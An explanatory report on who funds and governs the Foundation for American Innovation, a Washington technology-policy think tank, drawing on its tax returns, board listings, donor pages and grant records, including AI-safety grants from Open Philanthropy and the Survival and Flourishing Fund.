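# Who Funds and Governs the Foundation for American Innovation

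## What is the Foundation for American Innovation, who runs it and how large is it?

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a right-leaning think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on technology policy. It started in Silicon Valley in 2014 under the names Lincoln Labs and Lincoln Network, and became FAI in 2023. Its staff write reports and articles, testify to Congress and state legislatures, file legal briefs and run fellowships for policy professionals. Their subjects include artificial intelligence, nuclear power and the management of federal agencies. FAI describes itself as a 501(c)(3) public charity, a US legal status that allows it to receive tax-deductible gifts but limits its lobbying.

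Nearly all of FAI's income comes from donations. Its donors include technology companies and philanthropies that fund work on the risks of AI. Critics from opposite political sides have accused FAI of taking its views on technology from its donors.

### From the Lincoln Network to FAI

The early Lincoln Network presented itself more as a community of technology workers than as a source of policy papers. The Washington Times (2020) described a quarterly, invitation-only meeting of dozens of engineers, software developers and activists in Menlo Park, California. Garrett Johnson, a co-founder, told the paper that the meeting aimed to gather people "who believe in free markets and a light-touch approach". The organisation did not hire its first full-time employees until 2016.

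The Lincoln Network then added a policy staff. Zach Graves, who had run the technology programme at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, first appears as head of policy on the network's tax return (IRS Form 990) for 2019. He may have started in 2018, since the returns list only officers, directors and better-paid employees. By 2022 policy was the largest item of spending. The network reported spending $1.73 million on it that year, along with $1.03 million on a product studio, $365,000 on events and $313,000 on fellowships. It wrote that the studio "partners with donors" to build technology products for policy and social problems.

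Graves signed that return in September 2023 as executive director. It still listed the organisation as Lincoln Network Inc., a Delaware corporation with a San Francisco postal address. He had taken over running the organisation from Johnson, who stayed on as chairman, and by the end of 2025 his title was president and chief executive. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2025), Graves told supporters that the headcount had nearly tripled during the year and that FAI was becoming "the center-right's primary vehicle for shaping America's techno-industrial future". FAI moved into a larger headquarters on Capitol Hill in mid-2026.

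### FAI Action

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) launched FAI Action in March 2026 to advance energy and AI policy, according to its *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026). FAI Action is a 501(c)(4), so it can lobby without the limit that applies to charities, but its donors get no charitable deduction. The two are separate legal entities, and FAI calls FAI Action its "affiliated sister organization" for lobbying and legislative advocacy.

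Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, and Greg Beard, who directs the federal Office of Energy Dominance Financing, spoke at the launch party. In the same update, the Foundation for American Innovation claims that its research contributed to the FREEDOM Act, a bill on energy permits that Harder had introduced.

It is less clear who runs FAI Action. Emmet Penney became a senior advisor to it in July 2026, when he also took charge of FAI's own energy programme, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Emmet Penney to Lead FAI's Energy & Infrastructure Program* (2026). Neither that notice nor the launch notice names a director or a board. FAI Action began in 2026, and no tax return yet shows its income, spending or salaries. If it keeps calendar-year accounts, its first Form 990 is due by May 2027, or by November with an extension. If it employs its own lobbyists,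 quarterly reports under the federal lobbying law would show what it spends on them sooner, but not who pays for it.

### What the tax returns reveal

Most sizable American charities must file a Form 990 each year. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* (2025), the public can generally inspect the return. It lists income by broad type, spending, assets and debts, and names the directors, officers and best-paid employees, along with their pay. It also includes a governance checklist that covers loans to insiders, business deals with directors and dealings with affiliated organizations.

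Charities report donors' names on Schedule B, an attachment to their tax return. FAI has to complete one, according to its 2022 return, but a public charity may remove the names and addresses before releasing a copy. The public can therefore learn how much FAI received in a year and sometimes, from the amounts left on the schedule, how concentrated the giving was. Even the unredacted version is incomplete, because a charity that passes the IRS's test of broad public support only has to list donors who gave more than $5,000 or 2% of the year's contributions, whichever is greater. On FAI's 2024 figures, 2% would be about $102,000. A 501(c)(4) such as FAI Action discloses even less, because it has not had to give the IRS its donors' names since 2020.

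A researcher can get around part of this by starting with the donor. A private foundation, usually funded by one family or company, files a different return, Form 990-PF, which is public and must list every grant with the recipient's name and the amount. Many foundations also keep searchable grant databases, which tend to be quicker to use and give more detail about each grant's purpose. For example, the Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* records $1.7 million over 24 months from 2025 for a project on the future of the federal government. The Hewlett Foundation's older entry, *Foundation for American Innovation*, records $330,000 in February 2021 for *The Realignment*, a podcast that the Lincoln Network produced.

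This method doesn't identify people who give through a donor-advised fund. A donor pays money into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends where the money should go. The sponsor makes the grant, so its tax return shows a payment to FAI, but no public document names the donor unless the donor chooses to be named. Individuals who give directly also file no public list of their gifts, and companies don't have to publish their gifts and sponsorships. The public record is therefore more complete for foundations than for individuals or companies, which affects any estimate of which kind of donor matters most.

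### Income, spending and pay

The figures below come from *The Foundation For American Innovation*, FAI's page in a free database of these returns run by the news organisation ProPublica. An old classification code places FAI under health and rehabilitation.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2015 | $566,305 | $461,716 | $104,589 | $113,184 |
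| 2016 | $888,486 | $635,159 | $253,327 | $537,478 |
| 2017 | $1,684,910 | $1,530,645 | $154,265 | $656,308 |
| 2018 | $2,844,753 | $2,425,635 | $419,118 | $1,077,558 |
| 2019 | $2,573,058 | $2,369,119 | $203,939 | $1,310,804 |
| 2020 | $2,505,566 | $2,645,933 | −$140,367 | $1,169,168 |
| 2021 | $4,377,840 | $3,278,966 | $1,098,874 | $2,266,772 |
| 2022 | $3,932,822 | $4,347,192 | −$414,370 | $1,851,302 |
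| 2023 | $3,679,704 | $3,360,231 | $319,473 | $1,938,423 |
| 2024 | $5,149,927 | $3,719,664 | $1,430,263 | $3,427,251 |

Revenue grew about ninefold in nine years, but unevenly. It jumped in 2021, fell for two years and then rose 40% in 2024, while expenses that year rose only 11%. Accounting may explain part of the unevenness. A charity normally books an unconditional multi-year grant as revenue in the year it is promised, so one large pledge can produce a surplus in the first year and a deficit in the next. FAI ended 2024 with net assets of $3.43 million, equal to about eleven months of that year's spending. That is a reasonable reserve for a think tank, though donors may have earmarked some of it for particular projects.

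Contributions made up 99.1% of revenue in 2024 and have not fallen below 92% in any year since 2019. Before that, the Lincoln Network relied less on donors. In 2018, fees and other programme income came to $763,829, more than a quarter of revenue, compared with $42,816 in 2024. FAI has no product to sell and almost no investment income ($74 in 2024), so, like most think tanks, it could not keep its present staff for long if its donors all left at once. The number and variety of its donors therefore matter, but the Form 990 does not show either.

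About half of FAI's spending in 2024 went to salaries. Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes mainly on AI, had the highest salary, $255,126, up from $153,083 in 2023. Graves received $254,749, but his total compensation was slightly higher than Hammond's when benefits are included. Six other employees earned between $104,794 and $177,042, including the head of policy, the chief operating officer and two people who build software.

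These figures describe a smaller organisation than today's FAI, whose staff nearly tripled in 2025. The 2022 return lists 21 employees. In March 2026, the latest return on ProPublica's page was for 2024, and the 2025 return was not yet due. Graves's spring update quoted FAI's January review of 2025, which reported significant revenue growth but gave no amount. The 2025 return will be the first source for that figure.

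### The board

The board of directors has legal authority over FAI. The 2024 return lists 13 unpaid members: chairman Garrett Johnson, Kristen Soltis Anderson, Katie Biber, Mike Solana, Laurent Crenshaw, Allison Swope, Michael Kratsios, Aaron Ginn, Kmele Foster, Tamara Winter, Meg Reiss, Reihan Salam and Mark Johnson. The last three joined in April 2024. Graves also has a seat, which comes with his job, according to an older staff profile, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Zach Graves*. He is treasurer of the board of another Washington think tank, the Institute for Progress, according to the National Security Institute's *Zach Graves*. FAI and the Institute for Progress hold a series of events together.

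Several current and former directors have worked for technology companies or invested in them. Trae Stephens served from 2016 or earlier until at least 2022. He is a partner at Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that Peter Thiel co-founded, and a co-founder of Anduril, which makes weapons and surveillance systems for the military. Solana first appears on the 2022 return, and the Foundation for American Innovation still called him a board member in early 2026. He also made his career at Founders Fund, as head of marketing, and founded Pirate Wires, a media company that held a reception with FAI in early 2026. Ginn was the Lincoln Network's president until 2018, a non-voting board member in 2020 and 2021, and a full member from 2022. He co-founded Hydra Host, which supplies computing on the kind of chips that AI developers use.

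Kratsios has the most direct link to government. When he joined the board, the Foundation for American Innovation introduced him as a managing director of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. He earlier worked at Thiel Capital, another of Thiel's investment firms, and then served in the first Trump administration as the country's chief technology officer and in a senior Pentagon post. The foundation's announcement that he had joined is undated, but it uses the new name and he appears on the 2023 return, so he joined that year.

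He now directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to E&E News' *Trump AI directive could spur congressional action on data centers*. The Senate confirmed him in March 2025. It is unclear when he left FAI's board. A Form 990 lists everyone who served at any time in the year, so his name on the 2024 return shows only that he was a director for some part of it. That return gives the month when three members joined but lists no departures, which suggests that he was still on the board in December 2024, when Donald Trump announced his nomination. If so, he probably left between then and his confirmation. FAI's 2025 return should narrow the range.

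At least one of FAI's staff has moved the other way. Dean Ball helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan in the same White House office, then joined FAI in August 2025, according to FAI's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025). He left for a senior post at OpenAI in mid-2026. He kept a non-resident fellowship at FAI, according to its *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026).

Other directors have looser ties to the industry. Winter edits books for the publishing imprint of the payments company Stripe, and Foster is a partner in the digital media firm Freethink. Crenshaw has held policy jobs at Yelp and Patreon and once worked for Republican congressman Darrell Issa, according to *Laurent Crenshaw*, an entry in The Org's online staff directory.

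Stephens, Solana and Kratsios have all worked for Thiel's firms, though no return lists the three on the board together. Their shared background is decent evidence that FAI recruits from Thiel's circle but poor evidence that he funds it, because a director's former employer need not be a donor. Whether Thiel has ever given to FAI cannot be determined from the public returns. When FAI announced Kratsios's arrival, it attributed Micah Davis's departure to staggered term limits, which suggests that the board's membership changes by rule.

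For 2022, the Lincoln Network told the IRS that nine of its ten voting directors were independent. It also reported no loans or grants to insiders or large donors, and no business deals with them above the reporting threshold. But the IRS's definition of independence covers only a director's financial dealings with the charity itself, so a director whose company stands to gain from a policy that FAI recommends can still count as independent.

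### Pay from related organisations

ProPublica's tables show that several people at the Lincoln Network had income from "related organisations" from 2019 to 2021. Form 990 lists such income separately from what a person earned from the charity itself. Related organisations are, broadly, bodies that control the charity, that it controls, or that share its controllers.

| Pay from related organisations | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
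|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aaron Ginn | not listed | $270,720 | $270,651 |
| Garrett Johnson | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Jesse McKaig | $28,045 | $24,000 | $52,100 |
| Ian Patterson | $17,305 | $17,000 | $56,026 |
| Jacob Kozloski | not listed | $11,000 | $36,625 |
| Hans Yadev | $6,000 | not listed | not listed |
| Total | $101,350 | $372,720 | $465,402 |

Most of these people were Lincoln Network employees who also received a smaller sum from an affiliate, as one would expect if the two bodies shared staff. Ginn, however, was a non-voting member of the charity's board in 2020 and 2021 and received nothing from it. The affiliate paid him about $270,000 a year, more than Johnson, the charity's best-paid officer, earned from both bodies together.

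The affiliate cannot have been FAI Action, which did not exist until 2026. The affiliate's name belongs on Schedule R, which filers use to report related organisations, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule R (Form 990)* (2024). ProPublica's summary tables do not include that schedule or describe the work Ginn did for the money. The column records what the affiliate paid him but not where the affiliate got its funds, so it does not show that the charity's donors paid him. For 2022 the Lincoln Network reported to the IRS that it was related to another entity, that it controlled none, and that it had transferred nothing to a related tax-exempt body that was not a charity. It gave those answers for 2022 only, and by then the payments had almost ended. McKaig received $36,000 that year, and the returns for 2023 and 2024 show no pay from related organisations.

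## Who gives it money?

FAI received 56% of its 2025 income from philanthropic foundations and other nonprofits, 31% from industry and venture capital, and 13% from individuals. These shares come from its *FAI’s 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026), the January review that Graves mentioned in his spring update. Unlike the update, the review also gives FAI's 2025 revenue, which was around $20 million, four times the 2024 total. FAI calls these figures preliminary and unaudited.

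### The split between foundations, companies and individuals

The Lincoln Network began publishing its funding mix a year after it hired its first head of policy. It published *Lincoln’s 2018 funding breakdown and commitment to independence* in 2019 and *Lincoln’s 2019 funding breakdown and commitment to independence* in 2020. A third breakdown covered 2020. The last column of the table multiplies the companies' share by the total the organisation reported for the year.

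| Year | Foundations | Individuals | Companies | Stated total | Companies, in dollars |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 75% | 16% | 9% | $2.4 million | about $0.2 million |
| 2019 | 88% | 5% | 7% | $2.6 million | about $0.2 million |
| 2020 | 56% | 17% | 27% | $2.7 million | about $0.7 million |
| 2025 | 56% | 13% | 31% | around $20 million | about $6.2 million |

FAI appears to have published no funding breakdown for 2021 to 2024, even though, when it was called the Lincoln Network, it wrote in its post about 2020 that it now reported its funding mix every year. Its first quarterly update of 2026 didn't include a breakdown either.

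The companies' share nearly quadrupled in 2020. In June of that year, the Lincoln Network was still projecting a mix of funding similar to 2019's. In a later post, it claimed that the projection had held, since foundations were still its main source of money, but it did not explain the rise in corporate money or name any corporate donor. On a budget of $2.7 million, two or three large gifts could have accounted for the rise.

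The share has risen only four percentage points since 2020, but the sums have grown a great deal. Companies and venture capital firms gave $6.2 million in 2025, more than FAI's entire revenue in 2024.

The percentages are less precise than they appear. The $2.4 million stated for 2018 matches that year's spending on the tax return, not its revenue, which included substantial fees. The Lincoln Network didn't explain whether its percentages included those fees, some of which companies may have paid. The 2025 categories are also broader, grouping "nonprofits" with foundations and venture capital with industry.

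Google and Facebook were minor donors in the early years. Big technology platforms, including those two, gave about $24,000 in 2018, or about 1% of that year's total, mostly to sponsor events. The Lincoln Network expected their share to be less than 1% in 2019. It explained that it was joining arguments about the platforms' alleged bias against conservatives and wanted to avoid a perceived conflict of interest. The two companies' parents, Alphabet and Meta, are on FAI's current list of supporters, but FAI seems never to have updated the 1% figure.

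According to the January review, more than 150 donors contributed in 2025, with a median gift of $25,000 and an average of $145,000. The average is nearly six times the median, so a minority of donors must have given most of the money. If there were 150 donors, the smaller half gave at most $25,000 each, or $1.9 million together, and the larger half gave at least nine-tenths of the total. The Lincoln Network reported that no single funder accounted for more than 10% of its budget in 2018. The January review includes no similar statement for 2025.

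### The names on the current list

The Foundation for American Innovation's *About* page names 24 philanthropic supporters and 36 corporate supporters and event sponsors. The page gives the address of the new Capitol Hill headquarters, so this version dates from mid-2026 or later. FAI lists the names alphabetically. This section groups them by politics, mission or line of business, and some placements are debatable.

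| Kind of supporter | Names |
|---|---|
| Conservative and libertarian philanthropies | Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation, Diana Davis Spencer Foundation, DonorsTrust, Sarah Scaife Foundation, Searle Freedom Trust, Stand Together Trust |
| Centrist or liberal philanthropies | Arnold Ventures, Hewlett Foundation, Knight Foundation, Packard Foundation |
| Crypto foundations | Ethereum Foundation, Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web |
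| Funders of AI safety work | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Other philanthropies | Arthur N. Rupe Foundation, Beth and Ravenel Curry Foundation, Doris Duke Foundation, John Templeton Foundation, Miles Foundation, Proton Foundation, Recoding America Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy, Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Walton Family Foundation |
| AI developers and large technology companies | Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Cognition AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Reflection AI |
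| Energy companies | ExxonMobil, First Solar, NRG Energy, Oklo, Southern Company, Zanskar Geothermal |
| Investors | a16z, Lightspeed Venture Partners, Narya Capital, Paradigm Capital, Playground Global, XYZ Venture Capital, YCombinator |
| Other companies and trade groups | Astro Mechanica, Boom Supersonic, DuckDuckGo, Hadrian, Mozilla, New American Industrial Alliance, Qualcomm, Rainmaker, Shopify, T-Mobile, Uber, Ulysses, Variance, Waymo, Yelp |

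The philanthropies come from across the political spectrum. Stand Together Trust belongs to the giving network that the industrialist Charles Koch built, and the Bradley and Scaife foundations have backed conservative causes for decades. At the other end of the spectrum, the Packard Foundation lists its grant to FAI under "Just Societies". The companies' interests conflict too. DuckDuckGo and Yelp have long complained about Google's power in search, and the list includes both ExxonMobil and a solar panel maker. No single policy could please all these donors, which counts against the idea that FAI simply serves them. But the list doesn't give amounts, and one large donor could have more influence than thirty small sponsors.

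The list gives no dates either. FAI describes the names as supporters it "has included" over time, so the list may include both a company that once sponsored a reception and a foundation that pays salaries today. FAI also thanks its individual donors, who chose to stay anonymous. They gave about $2.6 million, according to the 2025 figures.

Some of the named philanthropies are intermediaries. DonorsTrust manages donor-advised funds, mainly for conservative and libertarian donors. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation runs many such funds for people who made their money in technology, and FAI put it first among its core supporters in January 2026. FAI probably counts these gifts as foundation money. If so, its 56% from foundations includes some gifts that individuals directed, and its 13% from individuals is too low by the same amount.

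FAI lists the Ethereum, Filecoin and Proton foundations among its philanthropic funders, but each is tied to a commercial sector with a stake in technology law. The Ethereum and Filecoin foundations are nonprofits, but each exists to support a particular blockchain network and the businesses built on it. The Proton Foundation is the main shareholder of Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email.

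FAI's policy rules out money from foreign governments and from entities with substantial ties to the countries that US regulations list as adversaries (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela). The policy names TikTok, Huawei, Tencent and the drone maker DJI. Companies from friendly countries can give, and Shopify, a Canadian company, is on the current list of donors.

### How the list has changed

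On its 2025 donation page, the Foundation for American Innovation thanked eleven foundations by name: Bradley, Diana Davis Spencer, Walton, Sarah Scaife, Hewlett, Rupe, Miles, Stand Together, Curry, Knight and Searle. It named no companies. All eleven foundations are still on the current list, which adds 13 philanthropies and 36 corporate names.

The list is longer partly because FAI has new donors and partly because it now discloses more of its existing ones. Coefficient Giving, for example, is one of the 13 additions, but it had recommended grants to FAI in 2023 and 2024 under its old name, Open Philanthropy. The 2025 donation page therefore omitted a major funder of FAI's AI work. Corporations also provided 27% of FAI's funding in 2020, long before the page listed corporate donors.

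The older lists also had gaps. In its post about 2020, the Lincoln Network left Hewlett out of its "current major supporters", although a two-year Hewlett grant from June 2019 was still running. That list was openly incomplete, as is the current one, which mentions other supporters at the end of each half without naming them. The January review named the Armstrong Family Foundation as a core supporter, but the About page doesn't list it.

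The Lincoln Network named the Charles Koch Foundation as a major supporter in 2019 and named the Democracy Fund, which eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up, in its post about 2020. Neither is on the current list, but Knight appears in all of these lists from 2019 to 2026.

### Sponsorship and the annual gala

FAI's largest known source of corporate sponsorship is its gala in Washington. The second one, in 2025, drew more than 500 people and over 45 sponsors, according to FAI. The sponsors included several leading AI developers, energy companies, venture capital firms and start-ups, as well as foundations and individuals. Laurent Crenshaw, by then FAI's chairman, hosted, and the speakers included Energy Secretary Chris Wright, Federal Communications Commission chairman Brendan Carr and Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office.

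A sponsor therefore gets its name in front of officials who may have power over its business. Carr's commission, for instance, regulates T-Mobile. FAI has not published a list of each event's sponsors, so the public can't tell whether T-Mobile paid towards that evening, or how much any company paid. FAI was again selling sponsorships for the October 2026 gala, with Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, as a keynote speaker.

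Palantir also held a book launch with FAI in early 2026, but it is not on the list of corporate supporters. The list may be incomplete, or Palantir may not have donated. Think tanks often hold events with companies that do not fund them, so the launch is weak evidence of a donation.

Sponsorship is also hard to spot in the tax returns. US rules let a charity record a sponsor's payment as a contribution if the sponsor gets little more than an acknowledgement in return. FAI's fees and other programme income were tiny in 2024, the year of its first gala, so most of the sponsorship money is probably counted as contributions, along with foundation grants.

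The Lincoln Network used to say it deliberately preferred funding from foundations and individuals over funding from corporations. FAI did not repeat that in January 2026, but stressed that foundations and nonprofits still provide most of its funding. That is true on its own figures, though the majority is much smaller than in 2018 or 2019.

### Grants of known size

Amounts are public for a minority of the gifts. Hewlett and Packard publish their grants in online databases. The Bradley Impact Fund, a separate charity from the Bradley Foundation, lists its grants in its tax return for 2024. The figures for the Curry foundation, American Policy Ventures and the Impact Fund's earlier gifts come from Grantable, a commercial service that compiles tax filings. The Knight figure comes from the recipient's announcement, the Lincoln Network's *Lincoln Announces New, $1 Million, Multi-Year Grant from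 the Knight Foundation* (2021). The table excludes grants for work on AI risk.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Term | Purpose | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Hewlett | $245,000 | 24 months | General support | Hewlett Foundation |
| Feb 2021 | Hewlett | $330,000 | 24 months | *The Realignment* podcast | Hewlett Foundation |
| July 2021 | Knight | $1,000,000 | Multi-year | Research, events, fellowship | Lincoln Network |
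| Oct 2021 | Hewlett | $100,000 | 24 months | General support | Hewlett Foundation |
| March 2022 | Hewlett | $300,000 | 24 months | General support | Hewlett Foundation |
| Sept 2022 | Hewlett | $200,000 | 12 months | General support | Hewlett Foundation |
| 2022 | Bradley Impact Fund | $25,000 | Not given | General charitable purposes | Grantable |
| 2023 | Bradley Impact Fund | $40,060 | Not given | General support | Grantable |
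| 2023 | Curry | $50,000 | Not given | Schoolahoop | Grantable |
| Oct 2023 | Hewlett | $150,000 | 5 months | General support | Hewlett Foundation |
| June 2024 | Hewlett | $165,000 | 12 months | *The Realignment* podcast | Hewlett Foundation |
| 2024 | Bradley Impact Fund | $45,120 | Not given | General support | Bradley Impact Fund |
| 2024 | Bradley Impact Fund | $60,000 | Not given | Schoolahoop | Bradley Impact Fund |
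| 2024 | Curry | $100,000 | Not given | Schoolahoop | Grantable |
| 2024 | American Policy Ventures | $50,000 | Not given | General support | Grantable |
| 2025 | Packard | $1,700,000 | 24 months | Future of Federal Government project | Packard Foundation |

Hewlett is the steadiest of these funders. Its seven grants total $1.49 million, a third of it for the podcast, and it lists a further two-year grant of general support under FAI's present name. FAI may spend general support on any of its work, but Hewlett wrote in its notes on the March 2022 grant that the money would support research and outreach on strengthening Congress, especially the scientific and technical expertise available to committees and support agencies.

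The Lincoln Network had more detailed plans for Knight's money, which it won through a call for research proposals. It promised events in technology hubs (such as the Bay Area, Austin and Miami), a larger fellowship for technologists, and a new line of research on media and the "creator economy" with its own full-time post.

Three of the smaller gifts went to Schoolahoop, an online tool that helps parents find schools. Grantable lists the Curry foundation's $100,000 grant for 2024 twice. The table counts it once because the identical entries may be duplicates.

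The Bradley Impact Fund's gifts to FAI almost certainly came from account holders whose names are not public. The fund describes itself as a donor-advised fund and had 258 donor-advised accounts at the end of 2024. Those accounts supplied $47.8 million of the $48.2 million it gave away that year. The relationship goes back to at least 2019, when the fund listed the Lincoln Network among its approved recipients without giving an amount.

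A Koch grant in 2015 would be the earliest on record, but it remains unconfirmed. The Charles Koch Institute (2016) reported no grant to Lincoln Labs or the Lincoln Network in its 2015 return, which had to list every recipient of more than $5,000. A grant could still have come from the Charles Koch Foundation, which the Lincoln Network later named as a supporter and which files its own return.

### How much of a year's income the named grants explain

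The best year to test is 2024, the latest with a full tax return. The grants in the table for that year total $420,120. Open Philanthropy also recommended $423,500 for AI safety work that July, according to the grant database of Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Together these come to $843,620, or 16% of FAI's $5.15 million revenue, excluding any money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If the second Curry entry is a real grant, the share is 18%.

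That sum omits at least one large grant. Impala, another commercial database, lists FAI's largest grant of 2024 at more than $493,000, larger than any counted here. It also lists Founders Pledge (a charity through which entrepreneurs donate), the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the Bradley Foundation as funders that year, but doesn't link any of them to that grant. Adding $493,000 raises the explained share to about a quarter.

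Grants from named funders account for a larger share of revenue in 2021. If the Lincoln Network recorded the whole Knight grant as revenue when Knight promised it, the Knight and Hewlett grants made up a third of that year's $4.38 million. The Knight grant alone would then explain about half of the increase in revenue from 2020 and part of the decline over the next two years.

There is even less public information about FAI's funding for 2025. Packard's $1.7 million is the largest grant to FAI with a public amount, but it equals less than 9% of the revenue FAI reported for the year, even if FAI booked the whole grant in 2025.

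## Who has paid for its work on AI?

Most of the money that public records connect to FAI's work on AI comes from two technology fortunes. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants mainly on AI risk, have announced six awards to FAI since 2023, totaling $3.5 million. Nearly all of that money seems to come from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, or from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. AI companies also sponsor FAI, but the amount each gives is not public.

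### The AI programme and its fellowship

FAI launched its AI policy programme in April 2023 and renamed it Super Intelligence Policy in November 2026, as Hammond wrote in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (2026). Hammond, who directs the programme, uses "super intelligence" for AI agents that pursue goals persistently and outperform human experts in several respects, and he thinks the leading models already qualify. His team's recent work covers the legal definition of a robot, AI-assisted cyberattacks, threats to encryption, and the risk that AI agents on government systems have "secret loyalties". FAI also works on other AI and technology questions under separate headings.

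FAI also runs an eight-week, part-time AI fellowship for conservative policy professionals in Washington. The first group started in June 2025 with a reception, described in FAI's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship Reception*. Fellows attend weekly talks and a weekend retreat, and write a short policy memo. FAI's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* page lists 38 people from the first two groups. Fifteen of them had jobs, fellowships or internships with members or committees of Congress, including three on the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

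It isn't clear who pays for the fellowship. Both that page and its successor, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, describe it as fully funded, with meals and retreat costs covered and a $1,500 stipend, but neither names an outside donor. The summer 2026 group had 20 places, so its stipends would cost at most $30,000. Staff time, meals and the retreat would add to that, but FAI could plausibly cover the total from general support. Or a donor may have privately earmarked money for it.

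### Open Philanthropy's two grants

The first known grant for FAI's AI work came in June 2023, two months after the programme began, when Open Philanthropy recommended $552,500 for policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety", which broadly means preventing advanced AI from causing serious harm. The dates are consistent with either FAI starting the programme in expectation of this money or Open Philanthropy backing a programme that already existed.

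The second grant, for $423,500, came in July 2024, according to Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give. The grant's stated purpose was again AI safety policy, but Open Philanthropy called it an "exit grant" that would provide operational support. Funders typically make exit grants when they don't plan to renew their support, to give the recipient time to find other money or wind down the work. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for leaving, and the exit grant is weak evidence that it was dissatisfied, since funders also leave when their own priorities change.

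There is no sign of a later grant from Coefficient Giving, the name Open Philanthropy adopted in November 2025. In May 2026, Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant records, listed only these two grants from Open Philanthropy on its *General Support* page, though it may have missed some. FAI's list of supporters uses the new name, but the list includes past donors, and FAI may have just updated the name.

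Moskovitz and Tuna supply the overwhelming majority of Coefficient Giving's funds, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026). In 2026, Moskovitz's money reached FAI again by a different route, when he appeared as a donor through SFF.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's four awards

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants, and wealthy donors pay them. Jaan Tallinn was the only donor behind its first three awards to FAI. SFF recommended $189,000 in the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023) and $518,000 in 2024 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). The 2026 award, which appears on SFF's running list, is the largest of the four.

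| Date | Recommended by | Amount | Whose money | Purpose |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $552,500 | Probably Moskovitz and Tuna | AI safety policy |
| Second half of 2023 | SFF | $189,000 | Tallinn | General support |
| July 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $423,500 | Moskovitz and Tuna | AI safety policy (exit grant) |
| 2024 | SFF | $518,000 | Tallinn | General support |
| 2025 | SFF | $777,000 | Tallinn | General support |
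| 2026 | SFF | $1,039,000 | Moskovitz $785,000, Tallinn $254,000 | General support |
| Total | | $3,499,000 | | |

The first five awards total $2.46 million. Including the sixth, about $1.76 million has come from Moskovitz and Tuna, if they also paid for the 2023 grant, and $1.74 million from Tallinn.

When the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) invited applications for 2026, it named only Tallinn as the funder. But Moskovitz supplied three-quarters of FAI's award, and Tallinn's contribution was a third of what SFF had recommended he give FAI in 2025. Tallinn may have given less because Moskovitz was giving more, but SFF doesn't explain the split in its list.

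### How SFF arrives at a sum

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method for allocating grants the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Several recommenders, who assess applications, each score how useful a grant would be. The donor then scores how far to trust each recommender, and software converts both sets of scores into grant amounts. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives enough detail to follow FAI's award for that year.

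1. FAI received approval for a "speculation grant" of $130,000. This is an early payment that also guarantees an application a place in the round. The people who approve these grants are chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser.
2. Twelve recommenders assessed the applications. Six sat on the main track and three each on the freedom and fairness tracks. For each applicant, a recommender estimated how much good the first dollar would do, and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall.
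3. The recommenders discussed their estimates and revised them.
4. Tallinn made the same kind of estimate about the recommenders, setting how much he valued letting each one direct his money, and how quickly that value fell as the person directed more of it.
5. The software shared out the budget in small amounts. Each amount went to the recommender whom Tallinn valued most at that point, and then to the applicant that this recommender valued most. As an applicant's total grew, its next dollar counted for less, so money began to flow to others.
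6. The software included one simulated recommender, whose estimates were the average of everyone else's.
7. Tallinn could adjust the results before settling on final amounts.

For FAI, the main track produced $402,000, the freedom track $355,000, the fairness track nothing and the averaged recommender $21,000. These add up to $778,000, but SFF published a total of $777,000 because it rounds each figure separately. The speculation grant counted towards the total, so $647,000 remained to be paid.

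The tracks don't restrict how FAI spends the money, though their names sound political. In its call for 2026, SFF described the freedom track as a search for ways to avoid concentrations of authority and use AI to strengthen freedom. The fairness track was about using AI to empower disadvantaged people. But recommenders on any track could fund any eligible applicant, and in 2025 they often funded applicants outside their own track. The $355,000 therefore shows which group of recommenders favoured FAI, and the whole award was general support.

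FAI's award grew by $259,000 from 2024 to 2025, and the freedom track accounts for all of that growth. Its contribution rose from $66,000 to $355,000, while the main track added only $14,000 and the averaged recommender's part shrank by $43,000. Most of the freedom track's increase came from its recommenders having more money to give. They directed $14 million across all applicants in 2025, up from $3.3 million the year before, and FAI's share of that money rose only from 2.0% to 2.5%.

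SFF's method deliberately favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited to fund, so an award also doesn't mean that the recommenders agreed about FAI. SFF warns against reading the results as the group's average opinion. It publishes sums by track, so the public can't tell which individuals backed FAI. But no recommender publicly objected to the 2024 or 2025 award, which SFF would have marked with an asterisk.

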